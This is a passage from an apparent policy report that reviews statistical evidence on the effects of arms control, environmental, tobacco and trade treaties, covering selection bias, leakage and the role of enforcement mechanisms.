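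Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They counted 13 earlier quantitative studies, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS. Six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu matched country-years inside the treaty with similar ones outside it, and compared whether the countries pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. They also accounted for how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, partly to capture its underlying preferences about nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, a reduction of 83 percent.

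That is a very large effect for this literature. Fuhrmann and Lupu also tested how much hidden selection would reverse the direction of their finding, and CSIS reports that it would take quite a lot.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the treaty does nothing, and that governments determined to get the bomb pursue it in 10 percent of years and other governments in 1 percent. To produce the two estimates, 63 percent of non-members would have to be determined to get it, but under 2 percent of members. That seems a large difference between two groups that look alike on everything measured. But if determined governments pursue the bomb in 30 percent of years, they need to make up only 19 percent of non-members and under 1 percent of members. That gap is easier to believe, since a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has an obvious reason not to join.

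Membership in other agreements may help researchers detect such governments. Kaplow (2015) argues that even if each nonproliferation agreement only screens its members, as von Stein argued about the IMF, a state's memberships together provide information about what it wants. He combines them into a nonproliferation score, which can still miss a government that joins everything to avoid suspicion.

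#### Few programs and rival causes

The study has thousands fewer independent cases than a trade study because so few states have tried to build the bomb. If every year of an active program counts as a year of pursuit, five programs lasting 13 years each would produce a rate of 6.5 percent over 1,000 non-member years. Removing one program would lower the rate to 5.2 percent. CSIS warns that reclassifying a few events can change a study's conclusions in this field, and historians often disagree about when a secret program began or ended.

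Alliances are another possible explanation for restraint. The United States might learn of an ally's weapons program and threaten to withdraw its troops, and the ally might then end the program and join the treaty to prove it. The threat would have caused both the restraint and the membership, but in a regression the restraint may look like an effect of the treaty. Researchers can control for whether a state has a nuclear-armed ally, but they rarely know what the ally said in private. SWP also considers the treaty vulnerable if the United States becomes less willing to lead, which suggests that American power accounts for part of the treaty's apparent effect.

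Export controls could bias the estimate in either direction. Supplier countries tightened their rules on nuclear technology after India's 1974 test. If those rules stop programs in non-member states, they shrink the gap between members and non-members and make the treaty look less effective. But the controls also became stricter as membership grew, so a study that does not account for this timing may attribute their effect to membership. Some of these controls are also part of how the treaty works, since it requires safeguards on nuclear exports.

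The treaty may also restrain states that never joined. If one country's membership reassures its neighbor, the neighbor has less reason to build a bomb even if it stays outside. Comparing members with non-members misses this benefit. Because governments also choose whether to join, CSIS concludes that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify with statistics.

Fuhrmann and Lupu provide the best quantitative evidence that an arms control treaty changes behavior. Their evidence supports the view that promises, inspections, export controls and American pressure have together prevented some weapons programs. It is much less clear how many of those programs the same governments would have pursued under the same pressure but without a treaty.

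### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the strongest. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while international inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years. During such an inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, which reduces the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe.

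In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which completed the destruction of all the stocks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. That total does not measure the convention's effect, because it does not show how much would have remained without the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. Chemical weapons had also lost much of their military value for states with modern air forces and nuclear weapons. The convention may still have made destruction faster and more complete, and its inspections gave each side evidence that the other was disarming too.

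Comparing members with non-members would not help much either, because only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Researchers could instead compare how fast states destroyed their weapons before and after joining, but they would still have to estimate how quickly governments would have disposed of old and leaking weapons without the treaty.

Syria shows the limits of counting declared stocks. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. International teams removed and destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes it declared. International investigators later found that the government had used sarin and chlorine against its own people after joining. The convention, backed by the threat of force, probably left Syria with far fewer chemical weapons, but it did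 not end their use. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of past agreements, concludes that treaties on weapons of mass destruction have curbed their spread and use, some more than others. For chemical weapons, that conclusion rests more on history than on a measured estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), states that join must immediately stop using, making and transferring these mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 of the 166 parties had finished destroying their stocks by 2025. Some of the other 72 never had any mines to destroy.

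These figures are again descriptive counts. States joined the treaty at different times, so a researcher could estimate its effect by comparing mine production in states that had joined with production in states that had not yet joined. The comparison would be misleading if governments joined after deciding that they no longer needed mines.

Casualties are an even worse measure, because they can reflect where people live as well as whether governments lay new mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, neither a treaty member, had the most casualties. In Syria, the number rose as people returned to already contaminated land.

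The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions raises the same difficulties. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only years later. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is harder to evaluate because it allows most arms sales. It requires governments to assess the risk that buyers will use the weapons for serious abuses, and to refuse certain sales. Researchers could not measure its effect from export totals, since a government could refuse the most dangerous buyers and sell more to everyone else. They would need to know which sales governments refused, and whether those sales would have been approved without the treaty.

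### Leaving the mine ban under threat

No state left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first quarter century. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reported that in 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal because of the growing threat from Russia. Lithuania had quit the cluster munitions convention earlier in the month of that recommendation. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal from the mine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

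By November 2026 the treaty had 162 parties, after the five withdrawals and Lebanon's entry. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National. Estonia also withdrew, but its defense minister said in 2025 that the country had no current plans to use such mines.

Ukraine has claimed to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty while it fights Russia, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine also cannot lawfully withdraw during the war, because if a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict is over. Ukraine makes and uses antipersonnel mines despite these rules.

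Five of 166 parties withdrew, which is only 3 percent, but most parties faced no comparable threat. Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, five left and only Norway stayed. The sample is tiny, and the five governments influenced each other, so the share that left is weak evidence about other regions or weapons. It does suggest that a treaty can have many members even when commitment is fragile among the states most tempted to break it. Before these withdrawals, Kuhn (2022) noted that researchers knew little about what makes arms control institutions resilient to shocks.

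The withdrawals are also some evidence that the treaty had constrained these governments. Poland ratified it in 2012 and finished destroying its stock in 2016, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*. It formally left on 20 February 2026 and announced that it would start making mines again. Poland would have had no need to leave a treaty it considered irrelevant. The treaty still affects Poland's arsenal after withdrawal, because Poland has to replace mines it might otherwise have kept. This benefits civilians if the threat passes before the new mines are ready, but it also gives threatened states a reason not to join such treaties.

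### Moving to other weapons

A treaty can reduce one weapon without reducing a state's military power. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lowered spending on large warships for more than a decade, while the great powers continued other forms of arming, as Coe and Vaynman point out. This does not prove that they moved the money. If a navy's spending on battleships falls from 60 to 20 after a treaty while its spending on other ships rises from 40 to 80, the treaty may only have changed what the navy bought. But if spending on other ships would have doubled anyway as rivalry increased, the treaty saved 40.

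The first agreement on strategic nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, has the same problem. It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, which gave both countries a reason to fit more warheads to each missile, and both did. But the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, so the agreement cannot have started the change.

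Members of the mine ban treaty can still legally use anti-tank mines. Poland, for example, has developed an unmanned vehicle to lay them. To find out whether a ban causes states to shift to permitted weapons, researchers would have to compare what members and non-members spend on them. Without that comparison, counting destroyed weapons may overstate how much a treaty limits a state's ability to fight.

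### Binding the strongest states

Thirty-five states remain outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States, Russia, China and India, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). The United States, Russia and China do belong to the NPT, but it lets them keep their nuclear weapons. SWP notes that it also serves their interests by limiting the number of nuclear powers and preserving their influence over allies. The NPT's success with smaller states is therefore weak evidence on whether a treaty can make a great power give up something it values.

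The agreements between the superpowers are better evidence, because they did limit American and Soviet weapons. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two governments used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. On this account, they accepted limits because both wanted to preserve the existing order. The treaties could still have had an effect, since two governments that want the same outcome may need a binding agreement to reach it. But the example would be less relevant to rivals if one expected to overtake the other.

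Skeptics doubt that even shared limits last. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that the country tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is an argument rather than a statistical finding, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports only part of it. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating that treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. By then the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. Its end did not restore those missiles, but it left both governments free to build new ones.

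## Environmental and tobacco treaties with shared targets

Countries can respond to a rival's secret missile building by building their own missiles. They have no similar response when a country breaks a pollution treaty, because polluting more in return would also harm the countries that kept it. Environmental treaties usually only set targets and call for members to report their progress. Each member can still benefit from the others' pollution cuts without making its own, which economists call free riding.

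The invented numbers below are for three identical countries whose sulfur blows across each other's borders. Each country can take three measures, and every measure helps all three equally.

| Measure | Cost to the country | Benefit at home | Benefit to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn cleaner coal | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Filter the smoke | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Close the plant | 9 | 2 | 6 |

A country acting alone will burn cleaner coal, because that costs it 1 and brings it 2. It won't filter its smoke, because that costs 4 and also brings it only 2. If all three countries filter, each pays 4 and receives 6, for a net gain of 2. But a country that doesn't filter while the other two do pays nothing and still receives 4, for a net gain of 4.

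A treaty that requires only cleaner coal will have perfect compliance and no effect if countries would have switched to it anyway. Economists use the term Nash behavior for each country doing what suits it best given what the others do. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, report that most of the economic literature expects environmental treaties to do little more than formalize such behavior. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, give a reason for more optimism. The same governments also deal with each other in the European Union, NATO and trade talks, so a country that free-rides on an environmental treaty may lose goodwill that it needs elsewhere.

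### Sulfur and nitrogen in Europe

In the 1960s, scientists began to link acid lakes in Scandinavia to sulfur from continental Europe. Acidification damaged or wiped out fish stocks across about 86,000 square kilometers of southern Norway. European and North American governments adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. It set no numerical limits, but later protocols, which states ratify separately, added them.

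| Protocol | Pollutant | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Sulfur dioxide | 30 percent below 1980 by 1993 |
| Sofia, 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | No higher than in 1987 by the end of 1994 |
| Geneva, 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | For most members, a 30 percent cut by 1999 |
| Oslo, 1994 | Sulfur dioxide | A separate ceiling for each country |

Members complied well. Together, the Helsinki members cut their sulfur emissions by more than half between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia members had cut nitrogen oxides by 9 percent by 1994, and 19 of the 25 had met their target. The protocol has no penalty for missing the target or payment for meeting it.

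But most countries that did not join the Sofia protocol would have complied with it too. Among the non-members for which Bratberg and his colleagues had data, all but two emitted less in 1994 than in 1987. Romania's emissions had fallen to 55 percent of their 1987 level after its communist economy collapsed.

#### Sulfur

*Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) found that countries that ratified the Helsinki protocol cut their sulfur emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Most European countries had started to reduce these emissions by the early 1980s, before the protocol existed. Britain and Poland, which both burned a lot of coal, did not join.

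Aakvik and Tjøtta used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. With only basic controls, they estimated that the Helsinki protocol reduced members' emissions by 6.2 percent a year from 1986 to 1993. Controlling for changes common to all countries in a given year did not alter the estimate. Allowing each country its own long-run growth rate halved it to 3.1 percent, with a standard error of 2.1.

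This estimate is statistically insignificant, but a cut of 3.1 percent a year would add up to 22 percent over eight years. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut of about 7 percent a year to an increase of about 1 percent. Aakvik and Tjøtta also assigned imaginary protocols to random countries in four different ways, 1,000 times each. The real estimate stood out from three of the four sets of placebo results, but not from the set that most closely imitated the real protocol. They concluded that the evidence was inconclusive. Their published version (2011) allowed each country a curved trend and reported no significant effect.

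Country-specific trends can correct for selection, but they can also hide a real effect. Imagine a country that emits 100 units a year for five years, joins a treaty, and then emits 96, 92, 88, 84 and 80, while non-members stay at 100. The treaty has cut its emissions by 12 on average. If a researcher fits a straight line to the country's emissions over all ten years and looks for a one-time shift at the treaty date, the estimated effect is a cut of only 2. The line slopes down because of the treaty, so the regression treats most of the treaty's effect as a trend. (The 2007 study is less vulnerable to this because it looks for a change in the growth rate.)

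Isaksen (2018), *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reran the 2011 study's method and concluded that it had found so little mainly because of the country trends. She used synthetic control instead, matching each member to a mixture of non-members. In 1990, Helsinki members emitted 22 percent less sulfur than their synthetic counterparts.

The timing makes it harder to attribute this effect to the protocol. With 1980 as the starting date, the gap had already reached 23 percent by 1985, the year the protocol opened for signature. When Isaksen instead used 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. She argues that governments acted early because the 1979 convention had made sulfur a priority. They may also have expected 1980 to become the baseline for future cuts.

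Isaksen acknowledges another possible explanation, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more inclined to ratify. By 1985 a government knew whether a 30 percent cut would be easy. France, for example, was replacing oil and coal power stations with nuclear ones for reasons that had little to do with acid rain. Matching countries on their emissions before 1980 does not account for nuclear plants that opened afterwards. Isaksen also matched on the share of fossil fuels in each country's energy use, but only for 1980 and with a weight of half a percent.

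Even if her estimate is right, the Helsinki protocol did not cause most of the fall in sulfur. Members' emissions fell from 100 in 1980 to less than 50 in 1993. If that was 22 percent below what they would have emitted without the treaty, they would still have come down to about 64, and well over half of the reduction would have happened anyway. (This is a rough comparison, because the two figures come from different datasets and end in different years.)

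UNECE (2022), the UN commission that administers the convention, credits more recent reductions to stricter emission standards and switching fuels. The protocols may have caused some of those standards, but power companies also switch from coal to gas because gas is cheaper.

#### Nitrogen

The evidence for the Sofia protocol is more consistent. In their 2003 draft, Bratberg and his colleagues found that members' emissions fell 3.4 percent a year faster than those of non-members. After they controlled for income, population, pollution from abroad and the end of communism, the difference was 2.4 percent. It was 2.1 percent in the version they published in 2005.

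At that rate, the protocol would reduce emissions by about 10 percent in five years and 19 percent in ten. Isaksen used a different method and different data and estimated 11 and 18 percent. She also found that the Geneva protocol had reduced volatile organic compounds by 20 percent after ten years. In the published version (2020), she again found that all three protocols had cut emissions well below what they would have been without the protocols.

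The 2003 comparison had only seven non-members, and it counted Belgium as one of them because Belgium signed in 1988 but did not ratify until 2000. If signing already changed Belgium's policy, the study understates the treaty's effect. On the other hand, the European Union began to require catalytic converters in all new cars after the Sofia meeting. Some of the apparent effect of the treaty, which had no penalties, may come from this EU directive, which European courts can enforce with penalties.

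### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. According to the UN Environment Programme, members have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls.

The protocol bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so staying outside became more expensive as more countries joined. Since the early 1990s, a fund paid for by rich members has also covered developing countries' additional costs of complying. Both measures make free riding less attractive. In the example at the start of this section, a country gained 2 by not filtering its smoke. Losing trade worth 3, or forgoing a payment of 3, would turn that gain into a loss.

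James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFC use were voluntary. The original Montreal Protocol only required members to freeze their use in 1989 and halve it about a decade later, yet many countries cut much more than this in the late 1980s. Murdoch and Sandler studied 61 countries and found that the cuts matched what each country would have chosen in its own interest. Countries with more political freedom made larger cuts. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

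This is good evidence that the original targets were not very demanding. It is weaker evidence about the treaty as a whole, because members tightened the targets to a complete phase-out after the years that Murdoch and Sandler studied. Some of the early cuts may also have been a response to the negotiations, since companies could see that stricter limits were likely.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, which leaves no non-members for comparison, but its different deadlines offer some evidence. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and production ended in roughly that order. That pattern would be surprising if the treaty did not matter, although substitutes also tended to reach rich countries first.

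Scientists can check what governments report by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had unexpectedly risen, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The episode shows that companies can break even a successful treaty, and that members are more likely to detect violations that leave traces outside the violator's territory.

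### Kyoto and carbon leakage

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels. Developing countries had no limits, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

Three studies estimate that Kyoto reduced the emissions of countries with targets by about 7 percent. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument for Kyoto commitments. They reasoned that governments that support international law tend to join both, and that the court does not affect carbon emissions. The method fails if such governments would have adopted greener policies anyway. Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) combined matching with difference-in-differences for 170 countries. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a version of synthetic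 control that estimates the effect on members as a group.

Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) also used synthetic control, examining the largest emitters with targets individually, and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced their emissions. This does not fully contradict the other studies, because a cut of 7 percent is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in a single country, while averaging across many countries removes some of the noise. But the three positive studies cover largely the same countries and years, so they are not independent confirmations. If those countries had another reason to emit less, all three studies could overstate Kyoto's effect.

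A cut in members' emissions may also overstate the benefit to the climate. Suppose a German steelworks that emits 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year closes, and a Chinese plant that emits 12 million tons replaces it. German emissions fall by 10 million tons, but global emissions rise by 2 million. Economists call this carbon leakage. A difference-in-differences estimate with China as the comparison would overstate the benefit even more, because it adds China's increase to Germany's cut and attributes a 22-million-ton reduction to the treaty.

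Aichele and Felbermayr measured leakage by calculating each country's carbon footprint, the emissions from making everything its residents consume, including imports. Kyoto had not reduced the footprints of countries with targets, even though their domestic emissions had fallen. Imported emissions had grown by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. They concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions. In a 2015 study of trade flows, they estimated that Kyoto commitments had raised the carbon content of imports from countries without commitments by about 8 percent.

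China's exports grew rapidly after it joined the WTO in 2001, around the time many countries ratified Kyoto. That growth could explain part of the increase if countries with targets happened to buy more from China than other countries did. Still, leakage is a plausible consequence of any treaty that restricts production in some countries but not others. An AI agreement could have the same problem if developers moved to countries outside it.

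### What researchers can say about the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Countries must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their targets. This makes joining easy. It also makes compliance even weaker evidence than usual that the treaty changed behavior, since a government can choose a target it already expects to reach.

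By 2026 researchers still had no credible estimate of how much the Paris Agreement had reduced emissions. Nearly every country joined within a few years, and the main exceptions, Iran, Libya and Yemen, are a poor comparison group for the rest of the world.

Forecasts of global warming have fallen since states adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The UN Environment Programme then expected 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century, and in 2025 it expected 2.8 degrees under the policies in place. Solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper over those ten years, which could explain some of the drop. But the agreement may have encouraged some of the investment that lowered their price, so researchers who subtract the whole effect of cheaper technology could underestimate the effect of the treaty.

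The American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement don't isolate the treaty's effect on emissions either. The United States first left in November 2020 and returned 107 days later, too soon for power plants or cars to change much. It left again in January 2026. The government that withdrew was also repealing domestic climate policies, so a later rise in American emissions would not show how much leaving the treaty had contributed.

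### Smoking after the tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, asks members to raise tobacco taxes, ban advertising, require health warnings and keep indoor public places free of smoke. It had 181 parties by 2019. Free riding is a smaller problem here than with pollution, because a country that reduces smoking gets most of the health benefits itself. The main resistance comes from tobacco companies.

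Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, collected data on 71 countries that smoke more than 95 percent of the world's cigarettes. They found no evidence that the convention had accelerated the fall in smoking. (Hoffman and Poirier also worked together on the 2022 review of treaties across all fields.)

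Because nearly every country has joined, they compared smoking after 2003 with what earlier data would have predicted. Their first method was an interrupted time series:

Δy(t) = a + b × t + c × After(t) + d × (t − 2003) × After(t) + e(t)

Here Δy is the yearly change in cigarettes smoked per adult, and After equals 1 from 2004 on. The coefficient b is the earlier trend in Δy, c measures any sudden shift after adoption, and d measures any gradual one. If the convention had sped up the fall in smoking, c or d should be negative.

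Both estimates were positive, and neither was significant at the 5 percent level. The estimate of c was 24 cigarettes (95 percent confidence interval −1 to 49), which suggests that the yearly fall may even have become smaller.

But this method uses a very demanding counterfactual. The estimate of b was −1.67, and the model's coefficients imply that the yearly fall in smoking would keep growing, from roughly 30 cigarettes per adult in 2003 to roughly 50 in 2015. Even if the convention had helped keep smoking falling at its 2003 pace, the result would still have counted as a slowdown.

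The second method forecast each country's smoking after 2003 from economic, political and other conditions, assuming that these would affect smoking as they had before. By 2008 the average adult smoked 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast. Differences of up to 364 were within the 95 percent prediction interval, so this method could have missed a reduction of 300 cigarettes per adult due to the convention. Moving the starting date to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year each country became legally bound did not change the main result of the time series.

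#### Rich and poor countries

Results varied widely around the world average. By 2013 the average adult in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and his colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have responded to stricter rules in rich countries by moving their marketing to poorer ones. If so, the convention may have increased smoking in some places, an effect similar to carbon leakage.

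The evidence for this explanation is weak. Incomes rose quickly in many poorer countries, which made cigarettes more affordable, and the forecasts may not have fully accounted for that. The two methods also give different results for high-income countries, where the interrupted time series showed no significant change. Both methods show that smoking in Europe began to fall faster, but the European Union required new members to adopt strict tobacco rules, which could explain the faster decline without the convention.

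#### Faster national policy

Researchers who study laws rather than cigarette consumption are more positive. In *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, a review written for an assessment that the convention's own members had commissioned, Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018) concluded that the convention had sped up smoke-free laws, health warnings, education campaigns and bans on sales to minors. Progress on taxes and advertising bans was slower. They also reviewed 128 studies of individual measures and found strong evidence that several, including higher taxes and smoke-free laws, reduce smoking.

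Their review appeared a year before the study of cigarette consumption, and both findings can be correct. Many countries enforce their tobacco laws poorly, and a modest benefit would be hard to see in world totals. If the convention led to new laws in countries with a tenth of the world's smokers, and those laws cut smoking there by a tenth, global consumption would fall by only 1 percent.

The review relied largely on reports of how many countries had adopted each measure over time, but that number might have grown without a treaty. Some countries had strict tobacco laws before 2003, and others could have copied them. To measure the convention's effect on policy, researchers could compare how quickly similar countries passed the same law before and after they ratified, though governments that were about to pass such laws may have ratified sooner.

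The convention may also help governments defend laws they have already passed. Tobacco companies used trade and investment agreements to challenge plain packaging in Australia and larger health warnings in Uruguay, and they lost. Chung-Hall and her colleagues expect these rulings to encourage other countries to adopt similar laws. A study of cigarette consumption that ends in 2015 would miss most of that benefit.

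## Which design features go with larger effects

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and the tobacco convention has no comparable penalty. Montreal has the better record, but the two treaties also differ in many other ways, including the number of companies affected and the price of substitutes. To learn whether penalties make treaties work better, researchers need to compare many treaties with and without them.

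In their 2022 review, Hoffman and colleagues compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance. Transparency mechanisms make members share information, oversight mechanisms provide for monitoring, and complaint mechanisms provide for rulings on grievances. Enforcement mechanisms punish members that break the rules, for example with financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement mechanisms went with larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman concluded that future treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement mechanisms "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

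### Two treaties with enforcement

This advice rests on very few treaties. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that two of the five environmental treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The comparison is therefore between two treaties with enforcement and 31 without. Having several studies of each treaty makes the averages more precise but doesn't increase the number of treaties with enforcement.

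Both treaties with enforcement are also environmental, so the result could reflect their subject rather than enforcement. Suppose these two have an average effect of 0.3, the other three environmental treaties average 0.2, and the remaining 28 average zero. The 31 treaties without enforcement then average 0.02, so enforcement seems to add 0.28. Among environmental treaties alone, it seems to add 0.1. A regression can control for subject, but its estimate for enforcement then depends on comparing two treaties with three. Even if enforcement made no difference, the two treaties that have it would show the two largest effects of the five one time in ten.

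The result also depends on how the team classified treaties. Down To Earth lists the European Convention on Human Rights among the treaties with estimated harmful effects, so it is apparently one of the 28 without enforcement. Yet its court issues binding judgments and can order governments to pay compensation. The team presumably treated the court as a complaint mechanism. The enforcement group has only two treaties, so adding this one could change the result considerably.

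Trade and finance allow a more balanced comparison, because nine of the 20 treaties had enforcement mechanisms. Poirier told Nautilus that these treaties worked whether they had enforcement or not. One explanation is that trading partners can punish each other without a special clause. Human rights treaties lack this reciprocity, as *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out, so a formal penalty might matter more there, but the review contains no human rights treaty that could show it. (The result for trade isn't the last word either, since some estimates of trade flows do show larger gains under more enforceable agreements.)

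### Rights and forest clauses in trade agreements

Many trade agreements now include clauses on human rights, labor or the environment. Only some make these clauses enforceable, so researchers can compare designs within one kind of treaty.

*Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2005) compared two kinds of trade agreements, using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. Agreements with "hard" human rights standards tie trade benefits to respect for rights, while those with "soft" standards do not. Governments bound by hard standards often became less repressive. Soft standards and ordinary human rights treaties made no systematic difference.

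When Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt retested this finding in 2013, using newer data on trade agreements and accounting for selection, they did not find that hard standards reduced repression. A government that expects to arrest its opponents has good reason to refuse a clause that could make it lose access to an export market. The governments that accept such clauses may therefore be those that would have behaved better anyway.

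*Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements* compared binding and non-binding clauses in trade agreements, using data from more than 180 countries over several decades. It found that the clauses had not consistently improved labor standards, environmental protection or civil and political rights. The paper used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison countries whose earlier trends resemble that of the country being studied, and to earlier years that better predict later ones. Unlike ordinary synthetic control, this method requires only the trends to match, not the levels.

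Enforceable clauses did not do clearly better either. World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports no significant relationship between enforceable clauses and labor conditions or civil rights, except that workers' representation got worse under enforceable clauses in agreements that did not involve the European Union. Non-enforceable clauses in such agreements were associated with worse results on some environmental measures, especially emissions. These harmful estimates are uncertain because the researchers tested many outcomes, and a few would be significant by chance.

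The newer results weaken the claim that penalties in a trade agreement reliably improve what governments do at home. They don't directly refute Hafner-Burton, who measured repression, such as torture and political imprisonment, rather than a broad set of labor and civil rights.

Forest clauses have a better record. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, Ryan Abman, Clark Lundberg and Michele Ruta used satellite data to measure forest loss after countries entered regional trade agreements. Agreements without forest or biodiversity clauses led to more deforestation, since better access to foreign markets makes it more profitable to clear land for farming. Similar agreements with such clauses did not cause this additional loss. The benefit was largest in tropical developing countries.

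This result is more convincing than most because satellites measure forest loss directly, so the data don't depend on what governments report or how strict a monitor is. The researchers also compared trade agreements with one another, which controls for whatever those agreements have in common. The result could still arise because governments accept forest clauses when they already plan to protect their forests.

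The same three economists, with John McLaren, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about child labour clauses in "Perverse effects of child labour provisions in PTAs" (preferential trade agreements), a chapter in CEPR's *Beyond Trade*. Such a clause could increase child labour even when a government enforces it. If exporters stop hiring children, more children may look for work in other businesses, which can then pay them less. Poor families may respond by having their children work longer hours.

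#### Agreements that cover more

Other researchers have asked whether trade agreements do more when they cover subjects beyond tariffs, such as investment, competition and product standards. They also call this depth, but unlike Downs and his colleagues, they measure it by counting provisions.

In 2014, Andreas Dür, Leonardo Baccini and Manfred Elsig used DESTA, their database of trade agreement designs, to reexamine trade flows. They found that trade agreements increase trade on average, but that deep agreements account for most of the increase. Aaditya Mattoo, Alen Mulabdic and Michele Ruta reached a similar conclusion with World Bank data, and also found that deep agreements divert less trade from outsiders than shallow ones do. VoxEU's *The Economics of Deep Trade Agreements*, a collection of studies using the World Bank data, adds that these agreements can help growth and development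 but risk dividing the world economy into blocs.

This is fairly good evidence that deeper agreements are associated with more trade. It is much weaker evidence about any single provision, because deep agreements tend to have more provisions of every kind, including stronger dispute settlement. Countries also negotiate deep agreements with partners they expect to trade more with.

### How common each clause is

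Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their agreements, to find out what treaties usually contain. In a 2007 article she reported that only about half had provisions for settling disputes. These provisions were more common when the underlying problem was difficult, for example because members were tempted to cheat, faced an uncertain future, or might later regret their promises.

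Claussen writes in *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions* that procedures for disputes between governments are well accepted and widely used in trade, unlike in other areas of international law.

Penalties are rarer than dispute settlement. Only 11 of the 53 treaties in the 2022 review had an enforcement mechanism. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) describes nine well-known environmental treaties. Eight provide for monitoring and seven for settling disputes, but only the Kyoto and Montreal protocols provide for enforcement. Neither set of treaties is a random sample.

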